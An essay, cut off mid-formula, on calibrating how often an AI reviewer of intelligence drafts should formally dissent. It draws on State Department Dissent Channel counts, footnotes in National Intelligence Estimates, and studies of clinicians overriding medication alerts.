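# Calibrating how often an AI intelligence analyst should register formal disagreement

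## What formal dissent is, and what changes when a machine can dissent

Formal dissent in intelligence analysis is a disagreement with an official conclusion, recorded under the name of a person or agency, that recipients must read and answer. People rarely dissent this way. An AI system that reads drafts before they go out could do so on every draft with almost no effort, so whoever runs it has to choose how often it should.

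### Judgments and estimates

Presidents and military commanders cannot sit in on a foreign cabinet meeting or inspect a rival's missiles, so they hand the job to an intelligence service. Martin, writing under a pen name as a counterintelligence analyst, calls this a delegation of "their senses and sense-making" in *AI and expertise*. The sensing is the collection of reports and images, and the sense-making is analysis, which produces judgments. *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rulebook that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issues for all American intelligence agencies, defines judgments as "conclusions based on underlying intelligence information, analysis, and assumptions". For example, a photograph of trucks at a border post is information. An analyst who takes the trucks to be carrying ammunition, because trucks of that type usually do, is making an assumption.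 "An attack this year is unlikely" is a judgment. When counting dissents, each checkable conclusion of that kind is one judgment, and a single paper may contain a dozen.

Under the same standards, analysts who give a likelihood must choose from fixed sets of terms, each term with its own probability range. The most familiar set is almost no chance (1–5%), very unlikely (5–20%), unlikely (20–45%), roughly even chance (45–55%), likely (55–80%), very likely (80–95%) and almost certain (95–99%). Analysts may also state a level of confidence, which concerns the sources and reasoning behind the judgment, not the odds of the event. They may not state confidence and likelihood in the same sentence. Because the terms have ranges, a colleague who would put the attack at 70% knows that she disagrees with "unlikely", and by roughly how much.

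In the United States, the most formal intelligence judgments appear in National Intelligence Estimates, papers in which all the agencies together assess one question, such as whether Iran is building a nuclear weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* describes how they are produced. The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts and outside experts under the Director of National Intelligence, circulates terms of reference, and one or more analysts write a draft. Senior officials from the agencies then review it together, a stage called coordination that can take a long time, before the agency heads and the Director consider the result. The estimate goes to the President, senior policymakers and the two congressional intelligence committees, and its conclusions are the Director's official position. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National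 Intelligence Estimates*, the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons took less than three weeks to produce, and the 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme took seventeen months.

Coordination tends to reduce differences. John McLaughlin, who ran the estimates process as deputy director of central intelligence, complained to the staff of the 9/11 Commission that negotiation waters judgments down. Any remaining disagreement goes into a footnote or sometimes a box in the text. The National Security Act provides for such "alternate views" whenever the Council thinks them appropriate. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (2005) gave an invented example. In the main text, the intelligence community believes that a country called Posiland has a long-range missile and is about to deploy it. In small type at the bottom, the director of some agency believes that there is no evidence of any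 such intent.

The best-known real footnotes are in the 2002 Iraq estimate. Most agencies held that Baghdad was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, partly because Iraq had tried to buy a large shipment of aluminium tubes that could be used in centrifuges to enrich uranium. The State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, dissented because it found the evidence too thin for that conclusion and doubted that the tubes were for centrifuges. The Air Force's intelligence director disputed a different judgment, that Iraq's unmanned aircraft were "probably" meant to deliver biological agents. Most of the estimate's key judgments turned out to be wrong, and on the nuclear question the dissenters were closer to the truth. A presidential commission later worried that vague wording could hide from readers that a dissenting agency knew more about the subject than the majority did. ODNI's standards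 now require analysts to tell their customers, the officials they write for, about significant differences in judgment.

All of these dissents came from agencies. An individual analyst who loses the argument inside her own agency cannot add a footnote, which is why a contributor to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* proposed a separate "analyst perspective" that would take one person's view straight to policymakers. An AI reviewer of drafts would be more like that analyst than like INR, because it would work inside one agency on papers that have not yet gone out. Someone would have to decide whether its dissents go only to the drafter or accompany the paper, as a footnote does.

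### Dissent about facts and dissent about policy

The State Department also has a Dissent Channel, which can be confused with formal dissent in an intelligence estimate. The department set it up in 1971, during the Vietnam War, so that diplomats and other staff could send objections to American foreign policy to the department's leadership and get a reply. Those objections are about what the government ought to do, whereas a footnote in an estimate is about what is true abroad or what is likely to happen there. An official who thinks the United States should stop arming some government would write through the Dissent Channel. If an analyst thinks that government will fall within the year and the draft estimate says it will survive, the analyst would press for a footnote.

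Analytic dissenters build up a record of being right or wrong, because events can eventually show whether a government fell. Whether arming that government was a mistake depends partly on values, so a track record can't settle it. American analysts must keep policy preferences out of their judgments, and the AI system considered here dissents only from analysis. The Dissent Channel, though meant for policy objections, is still useful evidence of how people behave when they can object formally and their careers are at stake.

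Complaints about process go through yet another channel. An analyst who thinks managers have slanted a paper for political reasons can go to an ombuds, even if she doesn't dispute the paper's conclusion. The ombuds is an independent official who looks into such concerns in confidence.

### Where AI stands in analysis

Machines already produce finished intelligence. In June 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which works with satellite and aerial imagery, said the agency was routinely circulating products that no human had touched. In Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, he said these products are labeled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) and that the label shows whether a machine interpreted the image, sent out the product, or both. He wanted commanders and the President to know the machine's role so that they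 could ask further questions.

The CIA followed with a written report. On 9 April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. It is unclear how much people contributed. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as written with no human involvement, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, calls it "fully autonomous". But SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, a summary by the think tank that hosted the speech, calls it "AI-assisted", which could describe almost any level of human involvement.

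Ellis's plans are more relevant to dissent than that first report. Semafor reports that the CIA plans to build AI "coworkers" into all its analytic platforms within two years. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* quotes Ellis as promising that such a tool "won't do the thinking for our analysts" but will help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, the profession's rules for sound analysis. He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

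A tool that checks drafts against those standards is close to one that can disagree with the drafts. The standards call for analysts to weigh plausible alternative explanations. If the tool points out that a draft omits them, it is editing, but if it weighs the alternatives itself and finds one more probable than the draft's conclusion, it disagrees with the draft. Weighing alternatives used to be slow work for people. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief in May 2026 argued that AI can now test alternative hypotheses at scale, though the agencies still lack common standards for how analysts should use the results.

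Later statements are similar but do not mention dissent. In a speech on 30 June 2026, which the agency published as *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, CIA director John Ratcliffe promised fast and aggressive adoption of AI but insisted that "only people can decide which path to follow". In September, the National Security Agency's cybersecurity chief expected AI to make tasks that now take days or weeks "much faster", according to *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

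No agency is publicly known to let an AI system register a dissent. The existing rules instead provide for people to challenge AI. Under ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the directive that governs AI across the American intelligence agencies, staff must be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" what an AI system recommends or finds, and they stay accountable for any analysis that draws on it. Its policy provisions neither mention nor rule out a system that challenges a person, but they imply that a human would be accountable for anything such a system put on record. Evidence about the right rate of dissent therefore has to come from related cases, chiefly human dissenters, medical alarms and experiments in which people take advice from AI, none of which is a close match.

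### A dissenter with nothing to lose

An analyst who dissents has to write the dissent and defend it in coordination, and she may be seen as the colleague who held up the paper. The consequences can be much worse. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) describes a campaign of firings and clearance revocations from which American intelligence officers are learning that "silence is the only job security".

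Deterrents like these lead people to save dissent for occasions when they feel sure and the matter is grave, but they also suppress some objections that were right. A machine has no career to damage, can read every draft its operators give it, and does not tire, so its objections go unfiltered, whether good or bad. Unless somebody sets a limit, it will dissent as often as its assessments differ from the drafts.

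A 2004 review of Iraq intelligence, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, found that the analysts who draft an estimate usually also wrote the earlier papers it draws on, and that little independent knowledge enters the process. A machine that read each draft fresh and had no stake in the earlier papers would be worth having, provided that it was actually independent and was right often enough.

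Too little dissent does harm because errors go unopposed. Neither of the two dissents made public from the 2002 estimate challenged its flat statement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which was also wrong. Too much dissent does harm less obviously. INR's objection on the tubes was one of two well-known footnotes in the document. Had it been one of sixty, most of them mistaken, a busy official would have had little reason to stop at it. Every dissent has an *attention cost*, the time and effort a reader spends on it whether it is right or wrong. Readers who keep spending that effort for nothing start to *override* the warnings, which means they dismiss them and go on as before. *Alarm fatigue* is the decline in people's response when warnings are too many or too often wrong, as when a nurse silences a bedside monitor without looking up because the last thirty alarms were false,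 and so may miss a genuine one.

### Terms for setting a rate

A *disagreement* is any material difference between the system's own assessment and the draft judgment. If the draft calls a coup unlikely and the system puts it at 70%, that is a disagreement, even if it never leaves a log file. A *formal dissent* is a disagreement that has gone on record. The *threshold* is the combination of stakes and confidence above which a disagreement becomes a formal dissent. A system that is equally sure the draft is wrong about a minister's resignation and about a coup might log the first disagreement and formally dissent on the second, because the stakes are higher. A designer can also add *tiers*, several levels at which the system can register a disagreement, such as a private note to the drafter between silence and formal dissent.

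Whether a dissent rate is appropriate depends on how often the drafts are wrong before review. This is the *base rate of error*, which is 15% for an office that gets 15 of every 100 judgments wrong. *Precision* is the share of dissents that turn out to be right. A reviewer who dissents twenty times and is right five times has a precision of 25%. *Recall* is the share of wrong drafts that draw a dissent, so a reviewer who objects to thirty out of forty wrong drafts has a recall of 75%. A system can easily raise either precision or recall by sacrificing the other. If it dissented from every draft, it would catch every error, but its precision would be no better than the base rate. A system that dissented only once a year, when it was certain, might never be wrong but would miss nearly every error.

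*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated system gives events a 70% chance, about seven in ten of them happen. A confidence threshold is only as good as the system's calibration, because a system that gives its judgments a 90% chance of being right will meet a 90% threshold even if only six in ten are right.

Suppose an agency runs an AI system that reviews 2,000 judgments a month before publication, and 90% of the drafts are right, so the base rate of error is 10%. The volume is plausible because American agencies produce thousands of assessments a year, and one assessment can hold many judgments. The 90% is a simplification, since it assumes that somebody can eventually tell which drafts were right. In practice that is often hard. "Unlikely" covers chances of up to 45%, so if an attack takes place, that alone doesn't prove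 that the analyst who called it unlikely was wrong.

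## How often people dissent formally, and why so rarely

The State Department's Dissent Channel is the oldest channel of its kind in the American government, and staff send about nine messages a year through it. The department had some 25,000 foreign service and civil service employees in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017), so that is about one message a year for every 2,800 employees. If the AI system in the running example objected to one in ten of the 2,000 judgments it reviews each month, it would produce 200 dissents a month. It would take about nine weeks to pass the 404 messages in the department's retired files, which span nearly half a century.

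### Counting the messages

Published counts of Dissent Channel messages look contradictory, mainly because they cover different years. *Dissent in the Foreign Service* (Bird, 1984), which drew on dozens of interviews by the journalist Kai Bird, reported that diplomats sent 123 messages from 1971 to late 1984. Later writers gave the same number for 1971 to 2011, which is the most misleading of the published counts. The total for those years must be higher, because The Foreign Service Journal (2011), the magazine of the diplomats' professional association, counted more than 250 messages in the first thirty years alone.

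Two other counts come from people with very different access to records. Berndt, a State Department historian, and Holzer, a diplomat who used to oversee the channel, had the department's retired files to draw on for *The State Department Dissent Channel*. In *Stifling Dissent*, a study for the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, Van Schooten and Schwellenbach (2020) had to rely largely on numbers that journalists had uncovered over the years.

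| Source | Period | Messages | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 1971 to late 1984 | 123 | about 9 |
| The Foreign Service Journal | 1971–1991 | 200 | 9.5 |
| Congressional Research Service | 1971–1995 | more than 200 | more than 8 |
| The Foreign Service Journal | 1994–2010 | 106 | about 6 |
| Berndt and Holzer | 1972–2017 | 404 | almost 9 |
| Van Schooten and Schwellenbach | 1971–2020, leaving out a surge in the late 1970s | no total | 5 to 10 |

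The record year is 1977 in every count that identifies one, but the total is 28, 30 or 33 messages depending on the count. Arthur Purcell, a labour officer in Melbourne, filed as many as a dozen of them, which would be more than a third.

The totals don't quite agree either. If 200 messages had arrived by 1991 and another 106 came between 1994 and 2010, the archive's 404 leave about 98 for 1992, 1993 and the seven years from 2011 to 2017, or about eleven a year. That is nearly double the rate for 1994 to 2010. Perhaps diplomats dissented more in the 2010s, or the archive holds messages that earlier counters missed, as the three figures for 1977 suggest. The discrepancy hardly matters here, since every long-run average in the table is ten or lower.

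The State Department publishes no running total of dissent messages, so the record since 2017 is incomplete. In November 2023, Pamuk of Reuters reported at least three cables opposing American policy on the war in Gaza. CBS News reported around the same time that staff normally send a handful of messages a year. Staff of USAID, the foreign aid agency that the Trump administration has since dismantled, won a 2025 award for a Dissent Channel message. One of them said in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) that the Secretary of State had publicly denied the cable existed.

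The channel seems to have survived. In April 2025 the State Department (2025) marked as "under review" the parts of its manual that cover the two offices that manage and monitor the channel. But another page of the manual still referred to the channel in May 2026, and there is no known change to the channel's own rule.

These are counts of messages, and one message can have many signers. Fifty-one diplomats signed one message on Syria in 2016, and nearly a thousand people signed one against the first Trump travel ban in 2017. The counts also can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many policies the staff could have objected to. An agency running an AI reviewer could calculate a rate, because it would know how many judgments the system had read.

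### The test for a footnote

The written test for a formal dissent in intelligence estimates is older than the CIA. In February 1946 the National Intelligence Authority, the cabinet-level body that supervised the CIA's predecessor, directed that intelligence reports note any "substantial dissent" by a participating agency. The Intelligence Advisory Committee, made up of the heads of the agencies' intelligence branches, applied the same test to the new National Intelligence Estimates in 1950. The 1946 directive did not define "substantial", so the agencies had to work out its meaning in practice.

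Sherman Kent, the Yale historian who ran the Board of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967, described how agencies dissented from estimates in *The Law and Custom of the National Intelligence Estimate*. Changes of wording settled most objections during coordination. A representative who still disagreed could reserve his agency's position, and his chief then decided whether to dissent in a footnote under his own title. Kent contrasted dissents of substance with what he called captious dissent, which picks at a text without giving the reader a different view of the question.

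Anyone who objected therefore had to defend the objection against well-informed colleagues and then persuade a senior official to sign it. Nobody appears to have published a count of footnotes per estimate, so we can't compare their frequency with the nine messages a year. Kent's distinction is still useful for an AI reviewer, because a language model can find something to query in almost any paragraph, and most of what it finds will be captious in his sense.

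### Why so few people object

Rules are part of why formal dissent is rare. About 50 of the first 200 Dissent Channel messages concerned general matters such as housing allowances, and in April 1998 the department restricted the channel to substantive foreign policy. Messages fell modestly, from an average of 7.5 a year from 1994 to 1997 to just under six from 1999 to 2010, and the drop could be chance, since single years ranged from one message to fourteen. Berndt and Holzer describe a further, looser restriction, that officers should turn to the channel when other options have failed or when time is very short.

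The rules also require a lot of work from the people who receive each message. The Policy Planning Staff, which advises the Secretary of State, has two working days to acknowledge a message and 30 to 60 working days to send a substantive reply. Officials can do that nine times a year. If an AI system's dissents carried the same right to a reply, 200 a month would be more than any office could answer seriously.

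Much disagreement never reaches the channel because colleagues deal with it earlier, in memos and meetings. In 1984 Alfred Atherton, the head of the Foreign Service, suggested to Bird that falling use of the channel might represent "the success of the system". Ambassador Thomas Boyatt, for instance, let his embassy send cables containing the words "Our counsels are divided" and added a paragraph of his own where he disagreed. Phil Kaplan of the Policy Planning Staff thought an embassy should send only one assessment, but he too expected a good officer to get his views into it by talking to his superiors.

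Under President Carter, whose administration encouraged use of the channel, staff sent 75 messages in four years, or about 19 a year. Over the next twelve years, under Reagan and the elder Bush, they sent 84, or seven a year. Even without Purcell's dozen, the Carter rate is more than double the later one. If early settlement were the main reason formal dissents are rare, they should be rarer under leaders who welcome disagreement, because staff could object safely in a meeting. It looks as though many diplomats kept their objections to themselves when the leadership was less welcoming.

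In 2023, Eric Rubin, a former president of the diplomats' association, said the dissent channel was "healthier now than at any point in my 38-year career", according to Government Executive's *State Dept. employees praise Biden administration for encouraging dissent*. Yet people still thought staff used it only a few times a year. A friendly Secretary may be necessary for a surge in dissent but not sufficient.

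Fear of how colleagues will react deters people even where nobody threatens them. A Dissent Channel message goes over a supervisor's head, and one former diplomat told Van Schooten and Schwellenbach that it was a "nuclear option". Colleagues may think the sender failed to persuade anyone by normal means, or suspect that he wants to make a name for himself. NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have graded procedures, which make a small objection less dramatic. Holzer advises would-be dissenters to collect allies and show loyalty to the group first, but a busy officer may not have time to do so.

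Formal dissent usually achieves little. Of the dissents that Bird listed in 1984, only one clearly succeeded, a request for signs warning American travellers about the Pan-American Highway. Joseph Cassidy, a diplomat who challenged the embassy's political strategy in Iraq about five years after the invasion, recalls no formal reply. He learned long afterwards that his memo had merit, but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks". People who expect that outcome have little reason to risk their standing by objecting.

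Dissenters also have reason to fear reprisal, as Purcell's case shows. He reported from Melbourne that Communists were not running the Australian trade unions. The embassy disagreed and held up his reports, so he sent them through the Dissent Channel. His supervisors then gave him the lowest rating of his career, and he retired at the end of 1977. A year later the Foreign Service Grievance Board found that his supervisors had penalised him for using the channel. An expert witness told the board that the supervisor's three examples of Purcell's faulty judgment actually showed sound judgment. Purcell disagreed with the embassy largely about facts, so his position was closer to an intelligence analyst's than that of most people who use the channel.

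The rules forbid such treatment. Under the State Department's *Foreign Affairs Manual*, the inspector general investigates reports of impropriety involving the channel, and ambassadors must ensure that messages from their posts are handled properly. The offenders in Purcell's case were ambassadors, but the board would not put reprimands in their personnel files because, as political appointees, they had none. Boyatt lost his job as director of Cypriot affairs in 1974, within days of objecting to Henry Kissinger's policy on Cyprus. The fear persists. Diplomats answering the survey in AFSA's *Trust is Gone* (2026) described pressure to make their reporting fit political expectations.

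### What a costly dissent tells the reader

Someone who pays a price to object is probably surer of her ground than someone who objects for nothing. Economists call this costly signalling: an action is informative because people would not bother with it unless they had good reason. Bayes' rule shows how much difference the cost can make. The odds that a draft is wrong, once a dissent has arrived, are

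odds before the dissent × (chance of a dissent if the draft is wrong ÷ chance of a dissent if the draft is right).

In the running example, 200 of the month's 2,000 drafts are wrong and 1,800 are right, so the starting odds that a draft is wrong are 1 to 9. Suppose a reviewer who loses nothing by dissenting objects to 60% of the wrong drafts and 20% of the right ones. The reviewer is three times as likely to object to a wrong draft as to a right one, so an objection raises the odds to 3 to 9. The reviewer makes 120 correct objections and 360 mistaken ones, so a reader should give each objection a 25% chance of being correct.

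Now suppose that objecting is burdensome, so the reviewer drops the objections she is unsure of. She gives up half of her correct objections and 95% of her mistaken ones. That leaves 60 correct dissents and 18 mistaken ones, so the reader should give each a 77% chance of being right. The reviewer knows no more than before, but the reader can trust her dissents more because the burden has led her to submit only her stronger objections.

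Officials who have learned from human colleagues that a formal dissent is usually worth reading would at first give far too much credit to the objections of a machine that risks nothing by objecting, and might then start ignoring them. They could learn how selective the machine is only from its track record.

The benefit of making dissent risky also depends on which objections the risk deters. In the example, it worked because it deterred a much larger share of mistaken objections than of correct ones. Concern for her reputation can have this effect on an analyst, since she gains if events prove her right and loses if they prove her wrong. Punishment by an angry superior doesn't depend on who was right, because it comes before anyone knows. If fear deterred half of all objections regardless of quality, the reviewer would make 60 correct dissents and 180 mistaken ones. Precision would still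 be 25%, and she would let 60 more errors through.

Fear can also lower precision, because superiors may be angriest about objections that identify a real weakness. If fear removed three-quarters of the correct objections and half of the mistaken ones, 30 correct dissents would remain among 180 mistaken ones, and precision would fall to 14%. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured which pattern the Dissent Channel follows. Purcell's history suggests that at least some of the people who suffer for using it are right.

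This is why the human rate is a poor target for a machine. Between 1977 and November 1984, annual use of the channel fell from about 28 messages to three, which is unlikely to mean that American foreign policy had about nine times fewer faults in 1984. Nine messages a year is the number left after rules, early settlement, social penalties and fear have each reduced the total. A designer would want the machine to hold back weak objections, but would have no reason to make it withhold the ones people keep to themselves out of fear.

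### Does a habitual dissenter lose her audience?

An AI reviewer would soon dissent more often than anyone else in its organization. Among the American agencies, the State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, comes closest to having a reputation for frequent dissent, because of its dissenting footnotes in intelligence estimates.

By Bayes' rule, frequent dissent alone is no reason to discount an agency's objections. Suppose 200 of 2,000 drafts are wrong. One agency objects to 40% of the wrong drafts and 4% of the right ones, so it dissents 152 times and is correct in 53% of those cases. Another objects to 10% of the wrong drafts and 2% of the right ones, so it dissents 56 times and is correct in only 36%. The first agency dissents nearly three times as often, yet its dissents deserve more weight. Readers would know this only if someone recorded how often each agency's dissents proved correct,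 and they may well go by the number of dissents instead.

INR's experience with the 2002 Iraq estimate is some evidence that readers discount agencies that dissent often, but it isn't conclusive. INR's doubts about Iraq's nuclear programme were well founded but had little effect. In July 2003 a senior administration official told reporters that President Bush and his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, had not read the footnotes. If so, they overlooked INR's objection because they hadn't read it, not because INR objected too often. Separating the two explanations would require comparing how readers treated INR's footnotes with how they treated equally good ones from agencies that seldom dissent. No such comparison appears to be public, nor does any tally of how often INR's footnotes proved right.

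### When dissent becomes routine

Governments have tried to overcome the reluctance to dissent by appointing devil's advocates, people assigned to argue against the prevailing view whatever they think themselves. The idea gained support after October 1973, when American and Israeli analysts both failed to expect the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel. Reviewers concluded that analysts had trusted a shared assumption for too long, and American intelligence adopted devil's advocacy as one remedy.

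In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that a devil's advocate who objects as a matter of routine will usually be wrong, because the conventional view is usually right, and that officials will learn to indulge her and then ignore her. He argued from experience and did not count how often advocates were right or whether anyone listened. The arithmetic supports him on one point. Someone who must object to every draft objects to right and wrong drafts alike, so the ratio in Bayes' rule is 1 and the reader learns nothing from the fact that she dissented. In the running example, the draft still has a 10% chance of being wrong. Her arguments may be worth reading, but officials can only find that out by reading them all.

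Routine can blunt sincere dissent too. James Thomson, who worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House until 1966, called this the "domestication" of dissenters in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (The Atlantic, April 1968). George Ball, the under secretary of state, really did oppose escalation in Vietnam, and his colleagues responded by encouraging him to act as the in-house devil's advocate. They asked for his views from time to time and heard him out. Ball could feel that he had fought for his position, the others could feel that they had considered it, and the escalation continued. Thomson wrote that President Johnson used to greet another doubter, his aide Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

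Some diplomats suspected the Dissent Channel of working in the same way. In 1984, a group complained that it had become a means of "letting the system vent bottled-up pressures" without giving dissenters any real influence. A 2011 article in The Foreign Service Journal argued that the channel had succeeded by quieting internal dissent in a way the public could approve of. Berndt and Holzer disagree, arguing that messages often feed into policy reviews and change how leaders think about a problem years later, though most of the recent evidence for this is classified.

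An AI reviewer would be more like Ball than an appointed devil's advocate, since it would object only where its own assessment differed from the draft. Ball was sincere, but his dissent was easy to dismiss because everyone in the room knew which side he would take before he spoke. A system that called every reassuring draft too optimistic would be just as predictable, and officials could acknowledge its objections without acting on them.

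## What frequent warnings do to the people who receive them

Doctors who prescribe by computer already work with software that warns them about their decisions. It checks each order against the patient's record and interrupts with an alert if it finds an allergy, a risky combination of drugs or an unusual dose. The doctor then changes the order or overrides the alert. Hospitals have logged millions of these alerts, so medicine offers much better evidence than intelligence does on how people respond to frequent warnings from a machine.

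### Doctors override most alerts

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that staff at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of about 4.4 million alerts. On the wards, the hospitals' software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs doctors ordered.

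Overriding a wrong alert is the right thing to do, so an override rate alone can't show whether the doctors are careless or the alerts are poor. Somebody has to check each override against the patient's records. Reviewers did this for three kinds of alert, with very different results. The first row below comes from six intensive care units at a Boston teaching hospital. The second comes from *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, which covers primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard hospitals, and the third from *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*.

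| Alerts | Share that doctors overrode | Overrides in the review | Share of those that were appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five types of alert in intensive care | 88.5% | 2,448 | 81.6% |
| Drug interactions in primary care | 60% | 496 | 68.2% |
| Drugs that are risky for patients with weak kidneys | 78.2% | 289 | 29.4% |

In intensive care, about four in five overrides were appropriate. Some of the alerts were mistaken, such as when the software flagged two blood thinners while the doctor was replacing one with the other. Possible or definite drug injuries followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of harm were about six times as high for inappropriate overrides. This ratio is uncertain, however, because reviewers were sure that the drug was to blame in only four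 of the 56 injuries.

The kidney alerts are a counterexample. Doctors overrode nearly four in five of them, but fewer than a third of the overrides in the sample were justified. Prescribers who triggered more than 20 of these alerts overrode 90.5%, while the others averaged 70%. This gap is consistent with fatigue, although the first group may also have had different patients. At the other extreme, reviewers in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* judged only 7.3% of 382 alerts clinically relevant, but the study had deliberately picked drugs whose alerts doctors often override.

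Doctors can become numb to one kind of alert while still heeding another. In the Boston intensive care units, they overrode 97% of alerts about doses but only about 2% of alerts that a drug was unsuitable for an older patient. The researchers suspected that the alerts about older patients were more specific to the patient. Readers of an AI reviewer's dissents would probably become selective in the same way. If the system were usually right about troop movements and usually wrong about coalition politics, analysts might keep reading its objections about troop movements long after they had stopped reading those about politics. A single precision figure for the system would not show how much its accuracy differed between the two subjects.

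### Too many alerts, or too many repeats?

People might stop responding because they get too many alerts, or because too many of the alerts tell them nothing new. To separate these causes, Ancker and colleagues used the records of 112 clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York from January 2010 to June 2013. The records contained 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as flu vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. The researchers couldn't read that many alerts to find out which were informative, so they counted repeats, meaning alerts the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. About a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders were repeats, as were almost a third of the drug alerts.

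The share of reminders that clinicians accepted was 30% smaller for each additional reminder they received per visit and 10% smaller for every five-percentage-point rise in repeats, with the other factor held constant in each case. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, so a heavy workload doesn't explain the pattern. Clinicians also accepted a smaller share of drug alerts when more of them were repeats, but this link was weaker. They accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so acceptance had little room to fall further.

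If each additional reminder per visit cuts the share that clinicians accept by 30%, the number they accept is proportional to n × 0.7ⁿ, where n is the number of reminders per visit. That comes to 0.98 for two reminders, 1.03 for three, 0.96 for four and 0.84 for five. Beyond about three per visit, adding a reminder would reduce the number they accept, and the median clinician in the study received 3.2. This calculation treats a statistical association as causal, but clinicians who receive many reminders may differ from the rest in ways the records don't capture. The peak would also be at a different number for readers of intelligence. Still, the calculation shows how a reviewer that objects more often could correct fewer errors.

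Repeated warnings are a particular danger for an AI reviewer. When clinicians overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode later copies 88% of the time, or 99.9% of the time for drug alerts. Intelligence papers often restate earlier judgments, so a system that objected every time a draft called an attack unlikely would mostly repeat an argument the analysts had already considered and rejected.

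Ancker and colleagues found little evidence that people accept an alert less often simply because it has been in use longer. Of six reminders that the health centres introduced during the study, only one, for flu vaccination, showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a drop, and by late in the season many patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. But in an earlier experiment that they cite, doctors' response rate to an alert about patients who might join a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

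The effect of volume is not settled either, since an earlier review of override studies found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians dismissed. Removing bad alerts seems to help. After one children's hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts, its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. But removing alerts that everyone dismisses would lower the override rate even if nobody paid more attention to the rest.

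### How people adjust to an unreliable alarm

Alarm fatigue also occurs outside prescribing. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies of alerts from these monitors. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed, and in some cases hospital staff had deliberately disabled the alarms. A lack of complaints from staff doesn't always mean the alerts are useful, as an interviewee in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue".

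Most people keep responding to some alarms. Ancker and colleagues suggest that clinicians may be *probability matching*, or responding to an alarm about as often as responding has proved useful. A nurse who finds nothing wrong at three out of four alarms would gradually start answering only one in four. She may not realize it, because she is learning from the result of each response, not deciding on a policy.

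Matching is a poor strategy if the nurse can't tell real alarms from false ones before she responds. She should answer every alarm if a missed emergency is much worse than a wasted trip, and none otherwise. If she answers a quarter of them at random, she misses three-quarters of the emergencies and still makes many wasted trips.

Matching would also change which AI reviewer does more good. Take the two reviewers from the Bayes' rule example. The one that objects freely is right in 120 of its 480 dissents. Readers who match act on a quarter of them, so they correct 30 errors and follow 90 false leads. The selective one is right in 60 of 78, and readers act on about three-quarters of those, correcting 46 errors and following 14 false leads. The selective reviewer identifies half as many errors, yet the readers correct more of them. In general,

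errors corrected = correct dissents × precision.

Real readers would do better than the formula predicts, because they can judge a dissent's argument before acting on it, whereas a bedside alarm sounds the same whether it is true or false. The formula describes readers who have stopped reading the arguments.

An alarm can also fail by not sounding when something is wrong. Researchers who study automation separate *compliance*, acting when the alarm sounds, from *reliance*, assuming that all is well when it doesn't. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, and misses mainly reduce reliance. A drafter who finds that the AI reviewer has missed several of her errors will go back to checking her own work, which does little harm. If its objections are usually wrong, she will stop reading them and miss the correct ones too.

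That suggests false alarms do more damage than misses. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, note that earlier comparisons of alerting systems suggested the same. But the balance depends on how much harm a miss does. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of cockpit warnings about nearby aircraft, found misses harmful enough to justify some extra false alarms. For an AI reviewer, missing a mistaken judgment about an imminent attack would be closer to the cockpit case than missing one about a cabinet reshuffle.

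The cockpit study, citing Wickens and Dixon (2007) among others, reports that people would do better without an aid whose reliability is below about 75%, though they may keep depending on it. Reliability here is the share of all the aid's verdicts that are right, counting silences as well as alarms.

For an AI reviewer, that percentage is misleading, because when most drafts are right, a system can score well by never objecting. Suppose 1,800 of 2,000 drafts are right. A system that objects to 60% of the wrong drafts and 20% of the right ones gives the right verdict on 1,560 drafts, or 78%, so it seems to pass. But a system that never objected would be right about 1,800 drafts, or 90%.

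The study also states the threshold as a *sensitivity*, written d′, of 1.35. This measures how well an aid tells problems from non-problems, however common the problems are:

d′ = z(share of real problems that set off the alarm) − z(share of harmless cases that set it off),

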